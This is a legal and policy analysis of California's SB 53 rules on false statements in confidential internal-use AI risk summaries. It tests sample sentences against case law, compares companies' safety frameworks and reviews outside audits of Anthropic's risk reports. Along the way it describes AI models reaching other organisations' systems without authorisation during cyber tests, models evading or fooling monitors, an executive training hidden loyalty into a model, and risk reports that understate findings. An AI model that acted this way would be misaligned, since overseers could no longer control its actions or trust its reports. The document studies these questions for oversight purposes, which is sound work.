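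The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It gave the example of a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, unaware that a competitor released one with higher resolution a month earlier. Her statement is false, but it would have been true if she had said "I believe" they have the highest resolution, because she did believe it.

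A company can still be liable for a statement of opinion if the speaker does not hold the opinion, if the statement contains a false fact, or if it misleads people about the basis for the opinion. The executive would be stating a false fact if she said her televisions are the best "because we use a patented technology" and her company had no such technology. According to the Court, an investor who reads "we believe our conduct is lawful" expects the company to have made some meaningful legal inquiry, so the sentence could mislead if the company never asked a lawyer or if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

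Most readers of an internal-use summary would expect "we judge the risk to be low" to rest on some real assessment. That expectation seems especially reasonable when the company has all the evidence and the reader has almost none. In *Omnicare*, the justices cited an old common-law principle that someone with special knowledge who gives an opinion implies that they know facts that justify it. Cal OES does not receive the evaluation data behind a summary, so it has to rely on that implication.

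But the Court did not require a company to disclose every fact that weighs against its stated opinion. If one junior attorney doubted that a practice was legal and six more senior colleagues approved it, the company could say it believed the practice was lawful without mentioning the doubt, even if the junior attorney later proved right. An insider who was the only dissenter on a safety team would face the same difficulty, but one who could show that most of the team had objected, or that nobody had run the tests supposedly supporting the conclusion, would be in a much better position.

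Detail affects what a reader can infer. The Court thought that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" would suggest a more careful investigation than "I believe we have enough supply on hand to meet demand". A company that estimates the risk of a catastrophic incident at 0.1 percent would similarly imply more work than one that calls the risk "low". Hedges help the company because courts read an opinion together with its disclaimers. Courts also consider industry custom, so if AI companies routinely call risks low after limited testing, one of them could argue that no informed official would have expected more.

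SB 53 treats an innocent factual mistake more leniently than the securities law in *Omnicare* does. The television executive who flatly claimed that her company's televisions had the highest resolution would be liable under the securities law even if she honestly believed it. Under SB 53, she could rely on the good-faith exception if her belief was reasonable, though probably not if she had never looked at her competitors' products.

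It is also unclear whose impression counts under SB 53. The securities cases use that of a reasonable investor. The obvious equivalent for a confidential filing is a reasonable official at Cal OES, who may know the subject better than an average investor would. That official might be harder to mislead with jargon, but might also expect the word "assessment" to mean a good deal of testing.

### Vague praise

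Some statements are too general to be meaningfully true or false. Lawyers call them "puffery", and courts usually do not hold companies liable for them because no reasonable person would rely on them. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a federal appeals court treated the grass-seed slogan "Less is More" as puffery, but allowed a challenge to the claim that the grass needed 50 percent less mowing.

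A more recent example involved Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Investors sued, alleging that the companies had misled them about both the technology and the accident. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, describe how the court treated two phrases that Cruise considered interchangeable. The court held that investors could not sue over "fully driverless", because they would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car, but that they could sue over "Level 4 autonomy", because an engineering standard defines it and the court could compare the cars with the definition.

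The same reasoning would favor a company that told Cal OES it had "robust safeguards". No standard defines "robust", so an insider's evidence that the safeguards were poor might show only a difference of opinion. If the company had instead said it met a named security standard, or a numbered safety level in its own framework, the court could check whether that was true.

Puffery has a limit, though. "We maintain robust safeguards" would be false if the company had no safeguards, whatever "robust" means. The state could also argue that courts should apply the doctrine less generously to a document the law requires, since it was developed for advertisements and optimistic statements by executives. An official has more reason to take a mandatory risk summary seriously than a shopper has to take a slogan seriously. That argument seems reasonable, but it doesn't settle what evidence would prove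 a claim of "robust safeguards" false.

Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, advise companies to check their statements to investors for words such as "all", "every" and "fully", which can turn a general message into a testable claim. They say plain, nontechnical language is safer in public statements. They expect filings under AI laws to be more specific than public statements, because companies write them to meet specific requirements. SB 53 doesn't list specific requirements for the internal-use summaries, so a company that wrote them as cautiously as its public statements could avoid most testable claims.

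### Whether the error mattered

SB 53 prohibits only "materially" false or misleading statements. In securities law, a fact is material if it would be significant to a reasonable investor. In *Escobar*, the Supreme Court judged materiality by how a misrepresentation would affect its recipient's behavior, and called the standard demanding. The government could not make a requirement material simply by labeling it a condition of payment. If the government paid a clinic's bill knowing that the clinic had broken a rule, that would be strong evidence that the rule was not material.

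This could be a problem for California because Medicaid decides whether to pay each bill, while Cal OES makes no comparable decision after reading a summary. SB 53 does not let it deny a license or order a company to stop using a model. A company could argue that even a badly wrong summary would not have changed anything the state did, and that Cal OES had accepted vague summaries for several quarters without complaint.

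The state can reasonably respond that, according to the California Legislature's findings, the summary is meant to inform it even when no immediate decision follows. If errors were material only when they changed a licensing decision, the false-statement rule would hardly ever apply to a filing that involves no license. A more sensible test would be whether the truth would have mattered to an official trying to understand the company's risks, who might have asked questions or alerted the Attorney General.

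Under that test, a six-week monitoring outage, nearly half a quarter, would almost certainly be material if the agents could change training code, but might not be if they only scheduled meetings. Under *Escobar*, a company could also point to how the state responded to similar lapses elsewhere. If the state knew of several and ignored them all, its claim that this one mattered would be weaker.

### The Unfair Competition Law

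The Attorney General could also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, in which "fraudulent" has an unusually broad meaning. The state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, but not that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone relied on what it said. A literally true statement can meet that test. Courts usually consider how a reasonable consumer would understand the statement.

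A confidential summary fits this test badly because the public never sees it. The test becomes more useful if the company repeats the claim on its website or in a transparency report, though the company can still point to the surrounding text. Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic had used this argument to seek dismissal of a customer's lawsuit over Claude subscriptions. The company's argument, which is not a ruling, was that its terms clearly described the extra usage as applying per session, so they would not have misled a reasonable consumer.

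The Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices may help the state more. It generally allows a plaintiff to treat a violation of another statute as unfair competition, so a false summary that violated SB 53 could also violate this law. The additional penalty is small, at up to $2,500 per violation, but the court could also issue an injunction requiring the company to correct its summary. SB 53's own penalty section provides only for money.

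### Three sentences and three allegations

Suppose a company's summary contains one of three sentences: "We maintain robust safeguards," "We judge the risk to be low," or "All internal agent sessions were monitored this quarter." An insider then alleges that monitoring was off for six weeks, that the staff who assessed the risk disagreed with the assessment's conclusion, or that an executive secretly directed a model to increase his personal power. Assume that the agents could edit training code and that nothing else in the summary qualifies the sentence.

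The table shows which side each legal issue would probably favor if the insider's allegation were true. The entries are predictions based on the decisions above, since no court has ruled on such a case. "Open" means the answer depends on facts outside the allegation.

| Sentence | Allegation | Is it false? | Is it misleading? | Is it material? | Good-faith exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We maintain robust safeguards" | Monitoring was off | Company | State, if monitoring was the main safeguard | State | Open |
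| "We maintain robust safeguards" | Staff disagreed | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| "We maintain robust safeguards" | Executive misuse | Company | Probably company | Probably company | Open |
| "We judge the risk to be low" | Monitoring was off | Company, if sincere | State, if the judgment relied on monitoring | State | Open |
| "We judge the risk to be low" | Staff disagreed | Company, if management was sincere | State, if most of the team disagreed | State, if most of the team disagreed | Open |
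| "We judge the risk to be low" | Executive misuse | Company, if sincere | Probably company | Probably company | Open |
| "All internal agent sessions were monitored" | Monitoring was off | State | State | State | State, unless reliable-looking records were wrong |
| "All internal agent sessions were monitored" | Staff disagreed | Company | Company | Company | Company |
| "All internal agent sessions were monitored" | Executive misuse | State, if his sessions were unmonitored | State, if his sessions were unmonitored | Open | Open |

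The state has a clear case in only one of the nine pairs, where the insider says monitoring was off and the company said it was on for every session. Because the company claimed complete coverage, even a short outage is a problem for it, though a missing minute would probably not be material. The good-faith exception might protect the company if its monitoring dashboard had wrongly shown that everything was working and nobody had reason to doubt it.

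The same sentence cannot be used to check the allegation that staff disagreed with the assessment, because it is about monitoring and the alleged disagreement is about the level of risk. A precise claim helps check only allegations about the same subject, so a company could fill a summary with accurate figures about monitoring while leaving its main conclusion vague.

The statement "We judge the risk to be low" is easier to challenge than it looks. If the judgment depended on monitoring to catch misbehaving agents, a six-week monitoring outage would undermine its basis in the way *Omnicare* describes, but the state would have to show that the judgment depended on monitoring. The outage would do much less to undermine an assessment that rated the risk low because the agents were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

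When staff disagree about the risk, whether "we judge" is misleading depends partly on who "we" includes. If management sincerely disagrees with its own safety team, its stated opinion is not false. But an official would probably take "we" to include the people who did the assessment. If all of them thought the risk was high and management changed the conclusion, the sentence could mislead, much as a company could mislead by saying its conduct is legal when its lawyers had advised otherwise. Management might still rely on the good-faith exception if it had sound technical reasons for overruling the team and had written them down. The team's original version might also count as a separate assessment, which the company would have had to summarize.

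The statement "We maintain robust safeguards" is the company's safest choice. Only the monitoring allegation seriously threatens that statement, and only if the company's other safeguards were too weak to justify it.

### When a person directs the misuse

The allegation about the executive may be the most alarming of the three, but it might not contradict any of the sentences, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack or other listed crime only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. An executive who gives the model instructions and checks its work is supervising it. The model is also not evading its user's control, because the executive is the user and the model is doing what he wants.

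The definition of catastrophic risk also requires a foreseeable risk of a single incident that is deadly or costly enough. An executive might use a model to spy on rivals inside the company, influence officials or train hidden loyalty to himself into the next model. Any of these could give him dangerous power without creating such a risk, so a summary could omit them and still cover every catastrophic risk assessment the company had made.

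Some kinds of executive misuse would qualify. Expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon counts even if a person supervises the model. An executive who gave an agent a broad goal and then left it to carry out cyberattacks might not be meaningfully supervising it. The state could also argue that a model secretly serving one executive has evaded the control of its developer, the company. That argument has some force if the model hid its work from the company's monitoring, but less if it simply followed instructions from someone with a valid account.

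A statement that the company had followed its framework might also be false if the executive altered unreleased model weights without permission, even if his plan fell outside the definition of catastrophic risk. Section 22757.12(a)(7) requires the framework to describe how the company protects those weights from unauthorized changes or transfers, including by people inside the company.

Secrecy also complicates the good-faith exception, because the people who wrote the summary may have known nothing about the executive's project. Courts generally attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company, but they sometimes make an exception when the officer was acting against the company's interests. If the executive personally approved the summary, the company would find it harder to argue that it didn't know about the project.

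### What the state needs besides the insider's word

In a California civil case, one credible witness can be enough to prove a fact. But the company would question the insider's memory, motives and understanding of the system, and might produce several employees who remember the quarter differently. In *Omnicare*, the U.S. Supreme Court also required investors who challenge an opinion to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, which it called "no small task". A California court would probably want similar detail from the Attorney General.

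The best evidence on the monitoring allegation would be system logs that show when monitoring stopped, which agents were affected and what those agents did in the meantime. Configuration changes and repair tickets could confirm the dates. The state would also need to establish what the company meant by "monitored". If the company's internal policy counted a session as monitored whenever software stored a transcript, the company could say its statement was true even though nobody read the transcripts. The policy, the framework and earlier summaries might show whether the company had used the word that way before.

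Drafts would matter most in the dispute over the assessment. A draft history showing that the safety team rated the risk "high" and a manager changed it to "low" would be much more persuasive than the insider's recollection of a meeting. The state would also want to know how many people disagreed, how senior they were and what reasons management gave. Testimony from a second team member could show whether the objection was general or one person's doubt.

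Proving the allegation about the executive would require account records, the instructions he gave the model and evidence of what the model did. An insider who had only heard about the project from a colleague could give investigators a lead, but the state would still need the colleague's testimony or the records.

In all three cases, the state would need evidence of what the people who wrote the summary knew and checked. An email warning them about the outage before they filed would make the good-faith exception very hard to use. Without such evidence, the result might depend on who has the burden of proof. The California Assembly committee analysis described the September amendment as "exempting" statements made in good faith, and California courts usually expect whoever claims an exemption to prove that it applies. Under that rule, the company would have to produce its own records of how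 it wrote the summary or risk losing the defense.

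## What published company documents suggest the summaries say

Whether an insider can contradict a summary depends on its wording, and no summary is public. The closest substitutes are the same companies' frontier AI frameworks and occasional risk reports, which describe internal use publicly. Frameworks are an imperfect guide because they mostly contain plans, while a summary covers an assessment the company has already made. Risk reports are more like summaries, but companies write them for the public, which may change what they include.

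### Four kinds of statement

The sentences in these documents fall into four rough classes, depending on what an insider would need to contradict them.

- A checkable fact is a checkable claim about an event, a system or a number, such as "All internal agent sessions were monitored this quarter."
- A judgment with stated grounds gives a conclusion and a reason for it, such as "The risk is low because our monitoring caught every attack we staged." An insider can attack the reason without having to win the argument about the conclusion.
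- A bare judgment gives only the conclusion, such as "We judge the risk to be low," and leaves the insider to challenge the company's sincerity or its basis.
- A general assurance is puffery, such as "We maintain robust safeguards."

A promise belongs in the first class if a record could later show whether the company kept it. The boundaries are blurry, however. For example, a company's claim that its models write "most" of its code is checkable if the true share is 20 percent, but hardly checkable if it is 48 percent.

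### What each company promises about internal use

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closest to describing the document that Cal OES receives. Meta promises to regularly assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to give "relevant authorities" a summary, "as appropriate", in what it calls an internal-use risk report. It gives no schedule and does not name Cal OES in that passage, and "as appropriate" is weaker than the duty in SB 53.

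But Meta does say the report will contain evidence about the risks of internal use, particularly from monitoring and from tests based on specific threat scenarios. One scenario in the framework is a model that disables or corrupts its monitors. If Meta writes its summaries this way, an engineer who knew that monitoring had been off would probably find a sentence in them to contradict.

Meta also makes one official, the Director of Alignment and Risk, responsible for the internal-use reports. Under a protocol the company is still developing, employees' internal complaints about breaches of the framework would ultimately reach the same person. The director might therefore already know about a monitoring outage, which would weaken a good-faith defense.

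OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have no comparable passage in their frameworks, although METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, had published an example framework with a separate section on "Internal use risk reports".

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its designated framework under SB 53, does not mention the summaries or a schedule for them. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". It does not say which cases. SB 53 requires frameworks to cover that risk, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, but the summaries must also cover any assessment of other risks from internal use, such as whether an employee could use an internal model to help build a weapon.

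OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning might no longer hold. An investigator would want that document because it could show whether the company's conclusion depended on monitoring.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "high-risk internal deployments" as uses, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable severe threats. Once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before the company can use the model in this way. If a model becomes capable enough of evading basic oversight, Google DeepMind also promises periodic assessments of the risk that it is pursuing goals its developers did not intend, taking high-risk internal deployments into account. The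 company doesn't define "periodic".

Google DeepMind requires a review of its deployment safeguards against deliberate misuse by people only before external release. It considers insider misuse "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions. It calls this view its "current assessment", so SB 53 arguably requires the company to summarize it. The controls would do little to stop an executive who had passed the checks and had legitimate access. Google DeepMind's framework does not mention the Cal OES summaries, though the company aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's governance section thin and criticized its reliance on internal judgment.

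xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since June 30, contains very little about internal use. xAI promises to decide that a model's risks are acceptable before it uses the model as well as before it releases it. It does not mention California, Cal OES or the summaries. It commits to a full risk assessment at least once a year, with smaller evaluations possible in between. A company that assessed its models only once a year might have nothing new to put in three of its four quarterly summaries.

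xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) was more specific than the 2026 version that replaced it. In the 2025 version, xAI stated that it complied with SB 53 and listed the percentage of its code written by its own models among the information it "may publish". It also set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. The second limit was lenient, but anyone with the test results could have checked it. The 2026 version contains neither limit and refers to "risk tiers" without setting any out.

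Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, while its Frontier Compliance Framework exists to satisfy SB 53 and other laws. When Anthropic announced the framework, it said the document covered AI sabotage and loss of control, the risks most closely tied to internal use. It didn't mention the summaries in that announcement, though it did when it endorsed the bill.

Anthropic has published more about internal use in its risk reports. It wrote in its August report that Claude accounted for a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic also wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast. Charnock and colleagues note that the company had earlier reported that staff using Mythos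 Preview were on average four times as productive. OpenAI has occasionally published details too, such as its researchers' use of its coding tool Codex to monitor and debug a training run.

Other companies may also owe summaries. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published safety policies, including Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA. These three meet SB 53's revenue threshold, but they owe summaries only if they have trained a large enough model.

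### Sorting the statements

The table includes at least one specific and one vague statement from each company. The sample deliberately includes both kinds, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common each kind is.

| Company | Statement | Class | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude writes a "large majority" of merged production code | Checkable fact | Code records showing a share of half or less |
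| Anthropic | AI has made research faster, but not twice as fast | Bare judgment | Proof that the company believed otherwise or had no basis for the view |
| OpenAI | "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | Checkable fact | Settings that gave models open network access by default |
| OpenAI | "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" | General assurance | Proof that it had almost none |
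| Google DeepMind | "we will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" | Checkable fact | A very long period without one, after a model reached the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | Insider misuse is "effectively addressed by our baseline controls" | Judgment with stated grounds | Proof that the background checks or access limits were not working |
| Google DeepMind | "We conduct our risk management process as appropriate" | General assurance | Very little |
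| Meta | "We will also regularly assess the potential for catastrophic risk from internal use" | Checkable fact | A very long period without an assessment |
| Meta | "Meta maintains a robust internal governance structure" | General assurance | Proof that it had no real structure |
| xAI | It will do a full risk assessment "at least once a year" | Checkable fact | Twelve months without one |
| xAI | "xAI implements appropriate safety mitigations" | General assurance | Proof that it had almost none |

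The companies are most specific about security and procedure. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased model weights, and xAI lists encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring. Both are much vaguer about whether their safeguards are good enough. If their summaries follow the same pattern, an insider could fairly easily contradict a false claim about access controls, but would struggle to contradict the claim that the overall risk is acceptable.

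Some of this language looks like boilerplate. Apart from the company's name, the sentence in which xAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" matches OpenAI's for more than 20 words, and their sentences on internal governance are nearly the same. An official can learn little about either company from a sentence that fits both equally well. Both companies wrote their frameworks with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI in mind, which may explain some of the overlap.

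It would be possible to be more specific. Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions about internal models, including:

- whether models usually work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days;
- whether the company has tested if a model can consistently fool its monitors;
- which internal uses it prohibits;
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are.

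OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI do not answer these questions for their internal models in their current frameworks. This is partly because a framework is a plan and figures belong in a report, so the companies' summaries could well be more specific.

### Published ratings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed rating of these documents. It scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 54 percent.

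A company lost points for omitting a practice altogether, however clearly it wrote about everything else, so the median of 18 percent doesn't mean that 82 percent of the text was vague. Stelling and colleagues were also comparing a young industry with much older ones, and they scored written commitments rather than what companies did. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have since replaced the versions of their frameworks available at the time. None of the study's four categories isolates internal use, the part of the frameworks that matters most here.

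Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They concluded that this vagueness made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. If a summary calls a risk "acceptable" and the company has set no measurable limit, an insider can't show that the risk exceeded it.

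The researchers also found little sign of independent checks inside the 12 companies, seven of which scored zero on involving internal auditors. An internal audit could help an insider by producing a record that people outside the safety team had checked. Without one, a dispute depends more on the insider's word.

Broader ratings address the question less directly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six domains, according to Stelling and colleagues, and covers many safety practices besides frameworks. For Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, companies answer questions about specific topics. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* includes a question about which of seven methods the company uses to acquire training data, and the answer lists five, including web crawling and licensing. That answer does not concern internal use, but it shows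 that a company whose other statements are more general can give a checkable answer to a narrow question.

None of these ratings is an audit of compliance with SB 53. In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still treated how detailed frameworks should be as a choice for California to make. An auditor would have trouble failing a company for vagueness before the state had made that choice.

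### Reasons to expect franker filings

A company has some good reasons to tell Cal OES more than it tells the public. Competitors could learn from a public report how the company divides its computing power or where it uses AI in training, and might speed up their own work in response. Journalists could write headlines about an admission of weak oversight. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can avoid most of these problems by publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders in confidence.

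Some companies say they would treat governments differently from the public. In its 2025 framework, xAI said that it might redact what it published but give "appropriate government agencies" the full version when necessary. Google DeepMind lists evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk among the information it might share with authorities about a dangerous model. Both offers are conditional and neither concerns the Cal OES summaries, but they suggest that companies may tell governments more than they publish.

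A more candid summary might also protect the company. If the company tells Cal OES in April about the March monitoring outage, an engineer who reports the same outage in May gives the state little new evidence, at least for a case under the false-statement rule. A company that expects staff to report a problem may prefer to disclose it first.

### Reasons to expect thinner filings

Confidentiality keeps the summaries from competitors and journalists but not from the state, the only reader that can fine the company for a false statement. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may still find a company's internal practices concerning even if public disclosure is limited. A precise claim also carries more legal risk than a vague one.

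Lawyers may also strongly influence the summaries' wording. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to its framework, with help from other teams, and xAI describes continuing legal and compliance reviews of its risk management. A filing to a state agency probably gets at least as much legal attention as these public documents. Meta may be different, since it gives the job to its Director of Alignment and Risk, though lawyers could still edit the result.

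Secrecy also removes one of the main incentives for companies to be specific. Stelling and colleagues argue that public ratings can encourage companies to improve because a company's reputation affects its hiring and its relations with regulators. But nobody outside the state government can rate a secret summary or compare it with a competitor's. Cal OES could make up for this by asking follow-up questions, but it isn't required to.

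Judging from incentives, thinner filings seem somewhat more likely in a company's first year of reporting, because detail creates legal risk immediately but benefits the company only if an official notices it. A company with a strong safety team, or one that hoped to persuade California that stricter rules were unnecessary, could reasonably include more detail.

### The case for a short summary

Some vagueness would be legitimate. The Legislature asked for a summary, and a busy official may learn more from two clear pages than from 200 pages of test results. Some tests are also expensive to repeat every quarter. Charnock and colleagues point out that complex tests of AI agents need a lot of computing power and careful choices of method, and that companies could reasonably run them only for major model updates or every 90 days. Where the science is unsettled, an exact number can also make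 a result look more certain than it is. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic for this reason.

Security, which the business coalition raised in 2025, is an even better argument. A full account of how a company monitors its agents could help human attackers and, as Charnock and colleagues warn, a misaligned model that gained access to it. A company worried about a break-in at Cal OES could sensibly refuse to list monitoring gaps it had not yet closed.

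The security argument justifies leaving out how the safeguards work, but it doesn't justify leaving out every checkable claim about whether they worked. A statement such as "Monitoring of our internal coding agents was off for 19 days in March, and we have since restored it" would give an attacker very little to use in April. The percentage of training changes that a human expert reviewed is also fairly safe to share in confidence, although a very low figure would embarrass the company. Even a short summary can include claims that an insider could contradict. If a summary contains only assurances, security concerns explain some of what is missing, but probably not all of it.

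### How vague the summaries are likely to be

The published documents suggest that the summaries could vary widely in how many checkable claims they make. A summary that followed Meta's description of its internal-use reports would contain several, about monitoring and tests. One written like xAI's current framework would contain mostly assurances, with a few facts about security controls and assessment dates. All five companies have published at least some checkable claims about their models or procedures, so a summary with none would be vaguer than what they already tell the public. A summary could still have none, because it may be only a page long.

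A summary is most likely to be vague in its conclusion about the size of the risk. Companies rarely define an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms, and they have little reason to start in a document that could get them fined. An insider who alleges that a particular control failed is therefore more likely to find a sentence in the summary that contradicts the allegation than one who alleges that the company reached the wrong conclusion.

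No firm percentage is possible. Even if all five companies filed every quarter, Cal OES would have only about 20 summaries for 2026, and any rate calculated from them would mostly reflect how those five companies write. The rate would also depend on which statements were counted, since precise statements about encryption don't help check an allegation about monitoring.

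## What outside reviewers found when they compared company reports with internal evidence

The summaries are secret, so nobody outside the state government can see an insider contradict one. Since 2025, METR has done something similar in public by comparing several company risk reports with evidence from inside the company, usually Anthropic, which publishes long reports and invites METR to review them. Its findings give some indication of whether an insider is more likely to expose a false fact or a weak argument.

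These reviews bear directly on SB 53 because its false-statement rule covers public statements about catastrophic risk. A false claim in a risk report could therefore break the law even if the company never repeated it to Cal OES.

### Low risk, but for a different reason

Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 covers the company's models as of July 15, including one that only its own staff could use and that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its February report. It noted that the evidence might still support the earlier rating.

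*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

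The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for a low risk rating matters because the company files a new summary every few months. A company that rates the risk low because its models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe has to reconsider with each new model, whereas one that credits its safeguards can more easily repeat the rating. An insider who agreed with Jurkovic and colleagues could not contradict the sentence "We judge the risk to be low", but could dispute a claim that the safeguards kept it low.

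The reviewers also read examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding comes closest to describing a half-truth, because the public version could give readers too favorable an impression even if every sentence in it was true. Whether the public version was legally misleading would depend on what Anthropic had published about its monitoring and how clearly it had marked the gaps.

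Anthropic's August report disclosed at least one problem with monitoring. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a section of it on a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An engineer who reported that case to the Attorney General would be confirming what the company had already disclosed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic stated in its August report, with no apparent supporting evidence, that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR could check this claim against a private version of the report that Anthropic had shared.

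*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

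The public sentence was literally true by Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and that the company thought the true figure might be higher. METR concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

The private version is also evidence about whether companies write more candidly in confidence. Anthropic did in this case, but it was writing for an evaluator it had invited, which could not fine it.

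METR published its own, later estimate in November. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The remaining evidence includes a composite benchmark score, which combines results from many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

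- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.
- The composite score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, a guess that METR called substantially uncertain.

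These figures do not show that the August sentence was false. They are for October, while Anthropic was describing July. They also measure how fast the models were improving from all causes, while Anthropic's sentence was only about the effect of AI. If the pace had doubled and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it by a factor of about 1.8, which is below two.

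An insider's impression would be even harder to use. Brinsa reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. An engineer could sincerely tell the Attorney General about a twelvefold speed-up without contradicting "not yet by a factor of 2", because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run. Staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

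### The threshold Anthropic later said it had met

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

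On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

That explanation is consistent with the August report if Anthropic's expectations changed between July and November. If it already expected the speed-up in July, the threshold applied then. METR saw forecasts for a future model, but Anthropic redacted them. Outsiders cannot work out from the published evidence when the company's expectations changed, but someone who had read its forecasts in July could tell the state. Even then, the state would have to connect the threshold to catastrophic risk or to the framework Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, because the safety policy is voluntary.

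Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are, but an internal-use summary does not have to include such a list.

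### A count that was wrong

The clearest factual error was discovered almost by accident. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

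In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic's staff found a set that an earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

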